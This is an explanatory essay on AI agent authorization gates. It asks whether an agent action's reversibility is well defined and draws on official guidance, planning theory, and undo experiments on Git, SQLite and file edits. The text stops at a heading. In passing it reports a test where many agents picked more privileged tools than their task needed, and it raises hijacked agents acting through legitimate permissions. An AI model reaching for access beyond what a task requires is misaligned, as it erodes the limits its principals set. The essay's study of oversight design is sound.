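# Is the reversibility of an AI agent's action well defined?

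## Why permission rules ask whether an action can be undone

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools: it edits files, runs programs, calls online services or sends messages. A tool call is a request by the agent to run one tool with given arguments. In most current agents, a language model proposes a call, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next call. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Authorization is the decision, made before a call runs, about whether to allow it. Sometimes a person reads the request and approves it, and sometimes software decides alone. Many rules for agents now require a person's approval only when nobody could undo the action afterwards.

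Rules that ask whether an action can be undone supplement an older rule, the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is permission for a particular form of access, such as reading a file but not changing it. The principle is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. In the paper's first example of people with different authority, an airline reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. Both jobs are much the same every day, so an administrator can set the permissions once.

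### The trouble with listing permissions in advance

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to "fix the failing deployment". A deployment puts a new version of a program into service on the machines that customers use. The agent starts by reading the logs. It will need permission to delete files if the disk is full, to issue a new password if the old one has expired, or to alter the database if the new version needs a column that the database lacks. The best fix may be to put the old version back. The necessary privilege, meaning the smallest set of permissions that suffices for the task, differs in each case, and nobody knows which case it is until the agent has looked. If the engineer grants all these permissions at the start, the agent has far more power than any one fault requires, but with permission only to read logs, it can diagnose the fault and not fix it.

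The first difficulty Zhou and Zhang (2026) list in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* is that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority. In conventional software, programmers fix the possible sequences of calls in the code. An agent works out its sequence as it goes, and two routes to the same goal may use different resources, so permission for one may not cover the other. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) attributes the problem to the language model, which "represents all possible programs at once", so there is no single function whose needs a developer could list. According to the same paper, an agent typically has access to every tool, whether or not the task requires it.

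Knowing the task is not enough to determine the minimum permissions either, because the minimum has to hold at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments it may supply (a recipient, a path, an amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent inherits. Some tasks need only a few tools. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent summarising the open issues of one code repository needs two read-only tools on that repository. But agents do not reliably limit themselves to the tools they need when others are available. The same paper cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases.

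*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that companies settled for permissions by job role only because nobody could rewrite a human employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permission set when it assigns the work. This seems right for the repository summary but weaker for the failing deployment, where the task text doesn't include the cause of the failure. Least privilege remains the official ideal in any case. It is the first of ten principles for managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

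An organisation that cannot write the list in advance can still control the agent when it acts, by installing a gate that examines each proposed call and lets it run, blocks it or asks a person. The idea is decades older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment. The number of requests has since grown. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale. The gate therefore needs a test for picking out the calls that deserve a person's attention.

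Reversibility is an attractive test for two reasons. If the principal can correct mistakes, letting the agent make a few may take less work than having someone inspect every call. The test also seems to apply to a single call, such as deleting a file, without any knowledge of what the agent will do next or which permissions the whole task will need.

### How official and industry guidance uses the word

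IMDA uses reversibility twice, in slightly different ways. Its table of risk factors includes whether an agent's changes to data and systems are "easily reversed". They may not be if they trigger later obligations, as when the agent enters into a contract or a sale. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Later, it recommends human approval for "irreversible actions", such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The other three triggers for approval are high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves.

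The closest thing to a definition in any of this guidance is the phrase "easily reversed", which is a matter of degree, but the approval rule requires a yes or a no. The examples are not quite consistent either. The risk table treats scheduling a meeting as easily reversed, but scheduling one normally sends invitations, which are communications and therefore irreversible according to the approval list.

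A company in IMDA's framework shows what happens when someone has to apply the word. Dayos, which sells automation software, replaced its own IT helpdesk system with an agent and scored every type of request on severity, on whether anyone could undo the action, and on whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Share of tickets | Reversibility, as Dayos describes it | Examples | What the agent may do |
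|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Partially reversible | Accounting-code updates, corrections to links between systems | Diagnose and propose; an engineer approves |
| 10% | Limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

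Under this scheme the agent could not fix the failing deployment at all, although people commonly undo a deployment by restoring the previous version. The scheme also puts access requests in the top row and permission modifications in the bottom row, even though granting an access request appears to modify someone's permissions. Dayos may have good reasons for the split, such as the severity of the changes, but the reversibility column alone does not explain it.

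In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They call for human supervision particularly where actions "have high impact or are difficult to reverse", and they want organisations to classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say designers and operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The guidance does not define reversibility, and it uses the word in three ways. In the passage on classification, reversibility is a property of an action. Elsewhere it is a control that people apply after a task has run, listed beside auditing, and in the conclusion it is something to prioritise, along with resilience, when planning a deployment.

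*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives customers a simpler scheme with three tiers. In the "autonomous" tier, the agent takes low-risk, reversible actions on its own. In the "notify" tier, it takes medium-risk actions with an operator's knowledge. In the "approve" tier, it cannot take a high-risk or irreversible action until a person explicitly agrees. AWS does not define "reversible" or "irreversible", but it tells customers to encode the tiers as machine-readable policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can execute. The gateway can only enforce these policies if each action has a definite reversibility label, so whoever writes them has to decide what counts as reversible.

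OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes software security standards, has a verification standard for AI systems. Its chapter *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* requires a gate that blocks "privileged or irreversible actions" until a person approves them. The examples are code merges and deployments, financial transfers, changes to user access, destructive deletes and external notifications. Because the list mixes both kinds of action, a reader cannot tell which examples count as irreversible. Programmers routinely revert code merges, so those are presumably listed as privileged. The standard requires the gate at level 1, but it requires defined and tested compensating actions, where rollback is feasible, only at level 3. An organisation could therefore meet the level 1 requirement without ever having tried to undo an action.

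### The claim that reversibility belongs to the action

The boldest defence of the criterion is a proposal to amend another OWASP guide, *Agentic AI* (2025), which covers threats against agents and how to mitigate them. The proposer objects that the guide's approval rules depend on risk level, impact, domain or privilege, but not reversibility. They argue that risk, impact and domain are estimates, while reversibility is "an intrinsic, deterministic property of the action". Under the amendment, an agent could act alone if its actions only read data, expire by themselves, or can be rolled back by the engine that runs them. A person would have to approve actions that can be undone only through a separate process. Irreversible actions would need a person's approval and would also have to meet a threshold of evidence. A task with several steps would be classed by the least reversible action it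 could lead to.

If the claim were true, reviewers would see a short queue of requests that needed their review, which matters because tired reviewers approve requests without reading them. The gate would also limit the harm from an attack by any route, since a hijacked agent acting with legitimate permissions would still have to stop before taking any permanent action.

But the proposed classes themselves count against calling reversibility "intrinsic", because whether the engine can roll an action back depends on the engine. Suppose the agent repairing the deployment deletes a directory to free disk space. If the machine took a snapshot a minute earlier, an administrator can restore the directory. On a machine without snapshots or backups, the same call with the same arguments may destroy it permanently. Reversibility is therefore a property of the call together with the system it runs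 on.

Even though reversibility is not intrinsic, it may well still be easier to check than risk. Once someone has specified the system, an engineer can often look up whether it keeps old versions of files, and for how long. No comparable record exists of how likely a call is to cause harm, or how bad the harm would be. How much easier reversibility is to check depends on what is wrong with the definition in a given case.

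### Three ways a term can fail to be well defined

A claim that an action is reversible can be hard to judge for three reasons, each needing a different remedy. The claim may be incomplete, like "this suitcase is over the limit" when nobody has named the airline. It may be vague, like "this suitcase is heavy", which is clearly true of some suitcases, clearly false of others, and doubtful for those in between. Or its meaning may be clear but nobody knows whether it is true, like "this suitcase will arrive in Lisbon" when said at the check-in desk.

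The first is relativity, meaning that the term depends on something left unsaid. IMDA counts a scheduled meeting as easily reversed, which is true of the calendar entry but not of the invitations already in people's inboxes. These two answers are compatible because they concern different things. A deleted directory may also be recoverable for an administrator who has the backups but lost to a user who doesn't. The solution is to specify what must return to its earlier condition, who must restore it, and by when. The question may then have a definite answer, though different organisations can reasonably choose different specifications.

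Reversibility is also vague, because there are borderline cases even when everyone agrees on what is being compared. A deployment is easily reversed if engineers can restore the previous version of the program in thirty seconds, and not if they need three weeks, but no particular minute in between marks the change. Dayos's term "partially reversible" covers this middle range without defining where it begins or ends. A rule can set a limit, such as ten minutes of one engineer's time. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but the rule can still work.

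Last, a rule can fail because the gate lacks the information needed to apply it. A rule might define a deletion as reversible if the backup restores every file within an hour. But the gate must decide before the deletion, and if nobody has tested the backup, it cannot determine whether the deletion meets that definition. The same problem arises if an email can be recalled only before the recipient opens it. More careful wording does not help. People can settle some cases by testing the undo beforehand, but they need a default for the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems deny access by default and specify the conditions that permit it, because a mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices. For agents, that would mean treating an action as irreversible until there is evidence that someone can undo it.

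## Deciding what has to be restored

If a gate treats an action as irreversible until there is evidence of an undo, someone has to specify what that evidence must show. Restoration means returning the affected state to what it was before the action. Researchers have defined it formally in three ways: by a single inverse action, by a sequence of actions that leads back to the earlier state, and by the probability of returning to that state. All three definitions compare the state before the action with the state after the undo, but none specifies what counts as part of the state.

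### The inverse action

The simplest definition appears in work by Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, who want users to be able to change an agent's instructions while it is working. They separate the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the "world state", meaning the changes the agent has made outside itself. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

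exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Here exec(*a*) is the change that *a* makes to the world, the small circle means "after", and id is the change that leaves everything as it was. Doing the action and then its inverse must have the same effect as doing nothing. Flipping a two-way light switch satisfies the formula because a second flip is its inverse.

The paper's own examples are creating and deleting a file, and setting and unsetting a flag (an on/off setting). Both pairs satisfy the formula only from some starting states. Suppose the agent repairing the failing deployment turns on the website's maintenance mode, which shows customers a holding page. If the mode was off, turning it off restores the earlier state. But if another engineer had already turned it on for their own repair, the agent's call changed nothing, and the supposed inverse would let customers back onto the site during that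 repair. The flag is on after the agent's call in both cases, so it no longer shows what the earlier state was. The paper's rollback algorithm would make this mistake because it runs the inverse of each reversible action that it rolls back.

The file example also works in only one direction. Deleting a file undoes its creation if no file of that name existed before. Creating a file undoes a deletion only if someone saved the contents, since otherwise the new file is empty. Zhai and colleagues recognize this when they list "deleted unique data without backup" as irreversible, yet they also treat the reversibility class as a fixed property of each tool. They measure how adaptable a task is by the share of its tools that are reversible or have no effect, and they describe this share as "known before execution begins". But whether a delete tool is reversible isn't known until someone has checked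 for a backup of the particular file.

The paper makes a plainer mistake in defining its class of actions that need no undo, such as reading a file or querying a database. It calls these actions "idempotent" and says that they do not modify the world, but its formula, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), only requires that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once. Turning on maintenance mode satisfies this formula but changes the site. Deleting a file also satisfies it if the second attempt finds nothing to delete. The formula for "no effect" is exec(*a*) ≡ id. Programmers routinely use "idempotent" for calls that are safe to repeat, so a developer who followed the paper's formula could put a delete tool in the class that never needs rolling back.

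### A way back through several actions

Many actions have no single inverse but may still be undone in a few steps. Classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has studied this case the longest. It describes the world with a list of variables, and a state gives each variable one value. An action has preconditions, which are the values it needs before it can run, and effects, which are the values it sets.

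Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, posed the problem of finding, after some actions, a further sequence that returns the agent to the state just before them. They noted that this differs from ordinary planning because the state to get back to is in general unknown. In the notation of Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from doing *a* in state *s*, and *a* is reversible in *s* if some sequence of actions π satisfies

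*s* = γ(γ(*s*, *a*), π)

In their example, a truck drives from A to B on one-way roads and cannot turn round. If roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can reverse the trip by driving on through C. The inverse action is the special case in which π has one step.

Two stronger versions of the definition matter for permission rules. An action is *universally* reversible if it can be undone no matter which state it ran in. It is *uniformly* reversible, over some set of starting states, if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it for all of them. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) stress in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* that these requirements are independent. For example, turning on the maintenance flag is universally reversible, because the agent can turn it off again if it was off before and do nothing if it was already on. It is not uniformly reversible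 over both cases, because they need different responses and the flag no longer shows which case applies.

The difference is larger for a deleted file. If an agent has a tool that can write any text to any file, deletion is universally reversible, because for any lost contents there is some call that writes them back. This holds even if the agent has just deleted the only copy of a novel, since the definition requires only that such a call exists, not that anybody knows it. Deletion is not uniformly reversible, because no single call restores every possible file. Universal reversibility is therefore too weak for a permission rule unless someone has also recorded the starting state, which a uniform undo doesn't require.

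Chrpa and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an undo can be both universal and uniform exactly when some reverse sequence uses only variables that appear in the original action's preconditions. The problem with using other variables shows up if a reverse sequence also sets the language of the holding page. The original action can run whether the page is in English or French, but the reverse sequence always leaves it in the same language, so the result is wrong for one of the two starting states. If the sequence instead requires the page to be in English without setting the language, it cannot run when the page is in French.

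In July 2026, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues extended the result from particular actions to general templates, such as "load a package into a truck" for any package and truck, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*. They explain that a template can have a universal uniform undo only if its preconditions fully specify the starting state. This suggests a practical way to fix the inverse-action examples. "Turn on maintenance mode, but fail if it is already on" has a genuine inverse, because a successful call shows that the mode was off. "Create this file, but fail if the name is taken" has one too. A deletion could qualify only if the call itself stated the file's full contents, which means the caller would already have a backup.

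### How hard it is to decide

In the planning model, it is always possible to determine whether an action is reversible, but doing so can take a very long time. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known results. When an action has only one possible outcome and the set of starting states is described by a formula, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is as hard as deciding whether a plan exists at all. Every known method for problems of this kind can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the description. The problem is probably harder still when an action has several possible outcomes and the undo must succeed whichever one occurs.

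*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking for an undo of moderately limited length is harder than finding a plan under the same limit. This is because a claim of reversibility covers every state in the set, while an ordinary plan starts from one known state. For the general templates studied in 2026, no algorithm can answer every case if the starting states can be described by any sentence of first-order logic. With a fixed set of objects, the problem becomes decidable but needs, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially. The universal uniform version is only PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if the undo has to be reasonably short.

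These results rule out a gate that works out the reversibility of any proposed call from first principles. Someone writing a rule has an easier task, because they normally start from a documented undo and only have to check it. If the documented steps touch only variables that the action's preconditions already fix, one pass through the steps shows whether the undo works, whatever the starting state. The bigger practical obstacle is that all these theorems assume a complete list of the variables and of what each action does to them, and nobody has such a list for a company's computer systems.

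### The probability of getting back

An undo may also work only some of the time. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, gave a definition for this case in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The degree of reversibility of an action *a* in state *s*, within *K* steps, is

φ_K(*s*, *a*) = sup_π P_π(the agent visits *s* again within *K* steps, after doing *a* in *s*)

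In this formula, π is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, and "sup" means the best result any policy can achieve. With no limit on the number of steps, an action is reversible if its degree is 1 and irreversible if its degree is 0. If an agent gives up a reserved seat and has at best a 60% chance of getting the same one back, the degree is 0.6.

The step limit can change the answer even when nothing is random. The paper gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes round a warehouse. The player has pushed a box against a wall, and getting back to the starting position takes at least 17 moves. The push therefore has degree 0 for a limit of ten steps and degree 1 for a limit of thirty.

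The agents in the paper could not calculate this quantity, so they learned a substitute for it. A neural network looked at pairs of observations from the agent's past and predicted which came first. If an agent moves freely back and forth between two situations, each comes first about half the time, and the network can do little better than guess. If one always precedes the other, there is probably no way back. This method would give misleading results for an agent with a fixed routine. For example, a helpdesk agent that always opens a ticket before closing it may never reopen one, even if it can. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduced this risk by assuming agents that are still learning and act partly at random. *Learning to Undo* (2025) later criticised the method for comparing observations only within a fixed time window, which misses longer ways back, and for using the same threshold everywhere.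 These faults affect only the estimate, but the definition itself still depends on what counts as visiting "the same" state again.

### Drawing the state boundary

A state boundary is the stated list of what people compare before the action and after the undo. If *b*(*s*) stands for the listed part of state *s*, then an undo *u* restores the state when

*b*(*u*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*)

Whatever still differs after the undo is the residue. Some of it may lie outside the boundary, where the comparison will miss it.

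If the boundary includes the whole world, no action is reversible. By the time the undo finishes, time has passed, the computer has used electricity, and the log has entries for both the action and its undo. Zhai and colleagues avoid this result by leaving time and computing resources out of the state because nobody can recover them, which is sensible but is already a decision about the boundary. At the other extreme, a boundary with a single field makes almost anything reversible. If the rule compares only the number of messages in the "sent" folder, an agent that sends an email and then deletes it from that folder counts as having restored the state.

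Each of the three definitions gives different answers depending on the list of what has to be restored. For the inverse action, deleting a newly created file restores the directory's original set of files, but the directory's "last modified" time will normally have changed. In planning, Chrpa and colleagues keep the same roads in the truck example but change the list of variables and the drive action so that a truck can enter a location only if it is free. The drive from A to B is then no longer universally and uniformly reversible, because the way back through C works only when C is free. In the probabilistic case, Grinsztajn and colleagues built a small test world called Turf, in which grass turns brown when the agent walks on it. An agent that steps onto the grass and back again returns to its original position, but the grass is still brown. If the agent's observations had included a clock,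 the network could have put every pair of observations in order and classified every action as irreversible.

The shopping agent in Canonaco and colleagues' paper is closer to an ordinary business case. Its states record only how far a purchase has got: no item found, item found, item in the cart, order placed but not shipped, order shipped. Placing an order is reversible in this model even after shipping, because the agent can return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart. Canonaco and colleagues account for the expense by giving the return ten times the cost of any other step, but they treat it as a cost of the undo and not as part of the state. If the state included the customer's bank balance, and the seller charged a fee for returns, the same sequence would no longer restore the original state.

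Adding values to the list of what must be restored can make an action count as irreversible, but it can't make an irreversible action count as reversible, because an undo that restores twenty values also restores any five of them. Chrpa and colleagues use this fact to save work, since an action that can't be reversed in a simplified description of the world can't be reversed in the full description either. If a comparison on a short list shows that an undo failed, the undo also fails for any longer list that includes those values, while a successful comparison shows only that the values on the short list were restored.

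Some tools for agents already specify what must be restored when they label an action reversible. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a gate looks for an undo before it lets an agent's call run. A person must first list which tools reverse which others and, for each pair, name the "slot" (one recorded value of one item) that the reversing tool restores. Other entries mark a tool as having effects outside the system, which gives it a score of zero. The advantage is that anyone can read the list and object to it. But the gate misses any effect that the list's author forgot to enter, so Kang and colleagues describe the undo it finds as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed.

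The right list depends on what the principal cares about, so no definition can specify it. A reasonable starting point is to include every value that could change the outcome of a later action or decision. By that test, a directory's last-modified time belongs on the list if a backup program uses it to decide what to copy, and otherwise probably doesn't.

### What a Git reset and a dropped table leave behind

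Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested documented undo procedures on real tools against boundaries they had written down. One group of experiments used Git, which keeps the history of a set of files, and SQLite, a small database program. They ran six tools through 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the test text, and got identical results when they repeated everything from a fresh start.

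For Git, the comparison covered the latest saved version on the branch, the contents of the staging area (where a developer collects changes for the next version), the working files, and any markers of an unfinished merge. It left out Git's internal log of past positions, stored objects that nothing refers to, and the timestamps in Git's index. For SQLite, the comparison covered the database's structure and rows, but not their layout in the file on disk.

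| Action, then undo | Difference that remained within the boundary |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Git commit, then soft reset | None |
| Git commit that completes a merge, then soft reset | Three merge markers are missing |
| Unstaging a partly staged file in Git, then staging it again | The staging area holds a different version of the file |
| Creating an ordinary SQLite table, then dropping it | None |
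| Creating an SQLite table with automatic row numbers, then dropping it | An empty internal table is left over |

A commit saves a new version of the files. A soft reset moves the branch back to the previous version without changing the working files or the staging area, so it is the natural way to undo a commit. After an ordinary commit, it restored everything on the list. The exception was a commit that completed a merge of two branches. During a merge, Git keeps small marker files that record which version it is merging in, a draft message, and the mode of the merge, and the commit removes them. After the soft reset, the branch, the staging area and the working files matched their state before the commit, but the marker files were still missing.

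The undo would look successful to a developer who checked only the files, but Git needs those markers to record that the next commit has two parents. Without them, Git makes an ordinary commit, so the history does not show the merge, and a later attempt to combine the same branches may bring up the same conflicts. Waghmare and Sufi had provisionally labelled the commit tool as restorable because of the soft reset, and they conclude that the label needs a condition. They do not claim that the loss is unavoidable. Copying the marker files before the commit and putting them back after the reset would probably prevent it.

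The partly staged file is a similar case. A developer stages a file and then edits it further, so the staged and working versions differ. If an agent unstages the file and stages it again, Git stages the working version instead of the one the developer had chosen. If the two versions are the same, staging the file again restores the earlier state exactly. The tool and the undo are the same in both cases, so a label based only on the tool's name would be wrong for one of them.

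SQLite's leftover seems much less important. When a new table uses the AUTOINCREMENT option, SQLite tracks its row numbers in an internal table called sqlite_sequence. Dropping the new table leaves the internal one in place, but empty. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class creating a table as compensable, their term for an action whose undo reaches an acceptable state that is not quite the earlier one. The difference would not affect most applications, though it might affect a program that checks the database against an expected list of tables. If the boundary covered only tables made by users, the same undo would count as exact.

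These small experiments cover a few hand-picked cases, so they can't show how often undo procedures fail in general. But one repeatable failure refutes the claim that a soft reset always restores the state before a commit. The successes are weaker evidence, because the soft reset had also looked reliable until somebody tried it on a merge.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for calling an action exactly restorable:

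1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history that the principal can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal already has the power to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The first requirement fills a gap in the planning definition by requiring that the way back be known, not just that it exist. One of the database tests shows why this matters. An agent's tool updated some rows, and the experimenters then tried ROLLBACK, the database command for cancelling changes. It had no effect because the tool had already made the change final before returning its answer. When the experimenters had saved the old values first, a second update restored them. "In full" has to mean in full within the boundary, since otherwise no record would ever be complete. For calls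 like "turn on, but fail if already on", the successful call is itself a sufficient record.

Under the second requirement, whether an action is reversible depends on the principal. A log that lists everyone's old permissions meets the first requirement, but it is of little use to a principal who is allowed to read the log but not to change permissions. The second requirement also resolves an ambiguity in the planning definition, which requires that some available sequence of actions lead back to the earlier state but doesn't specify who must be able to carry it out.

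The third requirement differs from the first two because the principal cannot reverse what outsiders have learned or done by writing back an earlier value. Waghmare and Sufi deliberately kept outsiders out of their experiments, so the Git and SQLite results concern only the first two requirements. Even together, the three requirements do not protect changes that colleagues make between the action and the undo, because a perfect return to the earlier state would erase those changes.

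Under these requirements, deleting the directory to free disk space looks less safe than it did at first. A snapshot taken a minute before the deletion lacks anything that programs wrote to the directory during that minute. If only an administrator can restore snapshots, the engineer who gave the agent its task also fails the second requirement. The engineer could still get an accurate "restorable" label by having the agent copy the directory to another disk just before deleting it, with nothing writing to it in between, and by listing what the copy must preserve: the files' names and contents, plus their owners and access permissions if the repaired program needs them to start.

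## Accounting for others who react before the undo

Copying the directory before deleting it lets the engineer put it back later. But if a colleague has since created a new directory with the same name, nothing would stop the engineer from writing the old one over it and erasing the colleague's files. By contrast, the sender of a mistaken bank transfer cannot take the money back without the bank's help, even if the recipient has not noticed it.

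An undo can therefore depend on outsiders because their state has changed since the action, because it needs their consent or help, or both. A check for new files would protect the colleague but would not recover the money. Database researchers faced both problems long before AI agents existed, and they first handled them by delaying some actions until everything else had succeeded.

### Actions that no system can roll back

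A database groups changes that belong together into a transaction. Moving money between two accounts takes two changes, and the database must make both or neither. Until the transaction commits, which makes its changes final, the system can cancel it by restoring the old values from a log. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as dispensing cash. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, he gave two more examples, drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile. He compared the log to the string that led Theseus back out of the Labyrinth but did not revive the Minotaur.

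Gray's solution was to defer real actions until the transaction commits. A cash machine should complete every check that might fail before it hands over any notes. An agent follows the same design when it drafts an email and holds it until someone has checked the rest of its work.

Gray also counted commitment as a real action, although it may involve no physical device. His discussion of simultaneous transactions suggests why. Suppose one transaction records a delivery of ten chairs, and a second reads the new stock level and promises five of them to a customer. Cancelling the first would mean cancelling the second, which may already be final. Databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. After that, an ordinary update can be as hard to take back as cash, because other people may have relied on it.

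The same problem arises between programs that exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes a program that crashes and restarts from a state saved before it sent a message. The receiver now holds a message that the sender's restored state does not record as sent, so the receiver has to return to an earlier state too. Undoing the receiver's own messages may then force other programs to go back, and in the worst case every program returns to the beginning.

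A system can roll its programs back together, but it cannot undo a character that a printer has already printed. Before it releases any output, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem. An agent that has emailed a supplier faces a version of it. If an engineer restores the agent's memory to a point before the email, the supplier still has the message, and the agent may send it again.

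### Compensating for completed steps

Deferring every real action to the end does not work when later steps depend on other people's answers to earlier ones. Gray's example was a travel agent who negotiates flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer sees this as a single transaction, but the airline regards its booking as complete, and the travel agent cannot cancel it alone. The agent has to compensate by running another transaction with the airline to cancel the reservation. Gray proposed that each completed step should leave a record of the transaction that would compensate for it. If no program could do this, the compensation might just be a message asking a person for help.

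Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea in 1987 under the name "saga" (Colombo and Pace, *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, 2011). A saga divides a long piece of work into short transactions and pairs each with a compensation. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps, generally in reverse order. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* gives programmers similar advice, but notes that the compensations need not run in exact reverse order and that some may run in parallel.

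The drawback of a saga is that outsiders can see and act on its intermediate results. If the travel agent books the last room in a hotel and cancels two days later, the hotel has its room back, but a family that found the hotel full may have booked elsewhere, which the cancellation does not undo.

Compensations also vary greatly in how closely they restore the earlier state. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, argued that treating every committed transaction as irreversible does not suit long or nested work. In their model, correct compensations range from a traditional undo to a program specific to one application. A reviewer therefore learns very little from the label "compensable" until someone specifies the compensation.

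### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

An undo can harm later work, meaning legitimate changes that others make between the action and the undo, even when the principal controls everything the undo touches. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by adding a simulated colleague to their experiments. In the file tests, they saved a copy of a text file, let the agent edit the file, and tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The first wrote the saved copy back over the file. The second did the same, but only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to work out what the agent changed and tries to remove only that.

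They used four versions of the text, which differed in character set and line endings, and all four gave the same result in every case:

| After the agent's edit | Write back the saved copy | Write back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| A colleague edited a separate paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
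| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

In a fourth scenario, which brought the total to 48 observations, the system could not save a copy and withheld the agent's edit every time.

Writing back the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had edited the file, yet it would pass a test that compares the file with its starting state. The "only if unchanged" check protected the colleague's work in all eight but left the agent's mistake in place, including in the four where the edits were in different paragraphs. The merge did better in those four and left the overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

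In Git, a soft reset moves the branch back one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent did, using the reset to undo the agent's commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. This happened in both test versions. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest stopped the undo both times.

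The SQLite tests had a similar result. An agent created a table, and a colleague then added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state and destroyed the colleague's row, again in both versions. A guard prevented this by blocking the drop.

When the agent had changed a single row, checking only that row worked better than checking the whole file because it avoided unnecessary refusals to undo. The experimenters restored the old value only if the row still held the agent's value. If the colleague had changed a different row, the undo succeeded and left the colleague's change in place. If the colleague had changed the same row, the condition failed and the colleague's value remained.

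### What the undo should lead to

These results call for a change to the test of restoration. Let *r* stand for the changes that other people make after the agent's action *a* and before the undo *u*, and let *b* pick out the listed part of the state, as before. Returning to the starting state *s* would mean

*b*(*u*(*r*(*a*(*s*)))) = *b*(*s*)

An undo that satisfies this equation erases any of the others' changes that fall within the boundary. The better requirement is

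*b*(*u*(*r*(*a*(*s*)))) = *b*(*r*(*s*))

The right-hand side is the state that would exist if the others had made the same changes and the agent had done nothing.

Gray identified a condition that makes this possible. He wanted the undo of one transaction to commute with the actions of others, meaning that the order in which they happen makes no difference to the result. If *u* cancels *a* and also commutes with *r*, then

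*u*(*r*(*a*(*s*))) = *r*(*u*(*a*(*s*))) = *r*(*s*)

Suppose a shop has 50 chairs and an agent mistakenly adds 10 to the stock record. A customer then buys 3, which leaves 57 on record. Subtracting 10 gives 47, the correct number, because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Restoring the old value of 50 would erase the sale from the record. Gray knew of a commercial database that already used this property, but he wrote that nobody knew how far it would generalise. The three-way merge extends it to text when the edits are in separate places.

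The formula has no sensible answer when the later change was a reaction to the agent's. If a colleague corrects the spelling in a sentence that the agent added, that correction can't be made in a document without the sentence. A merge will usually detect this because the two edits overlap. But if a colleague reads a wrong price in the agent's paragraph and repeats it on the next page, the merge will remove the paragraph without reporting a conflict and leave the copied price in place.

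### Rewinding e-mail that people have already read

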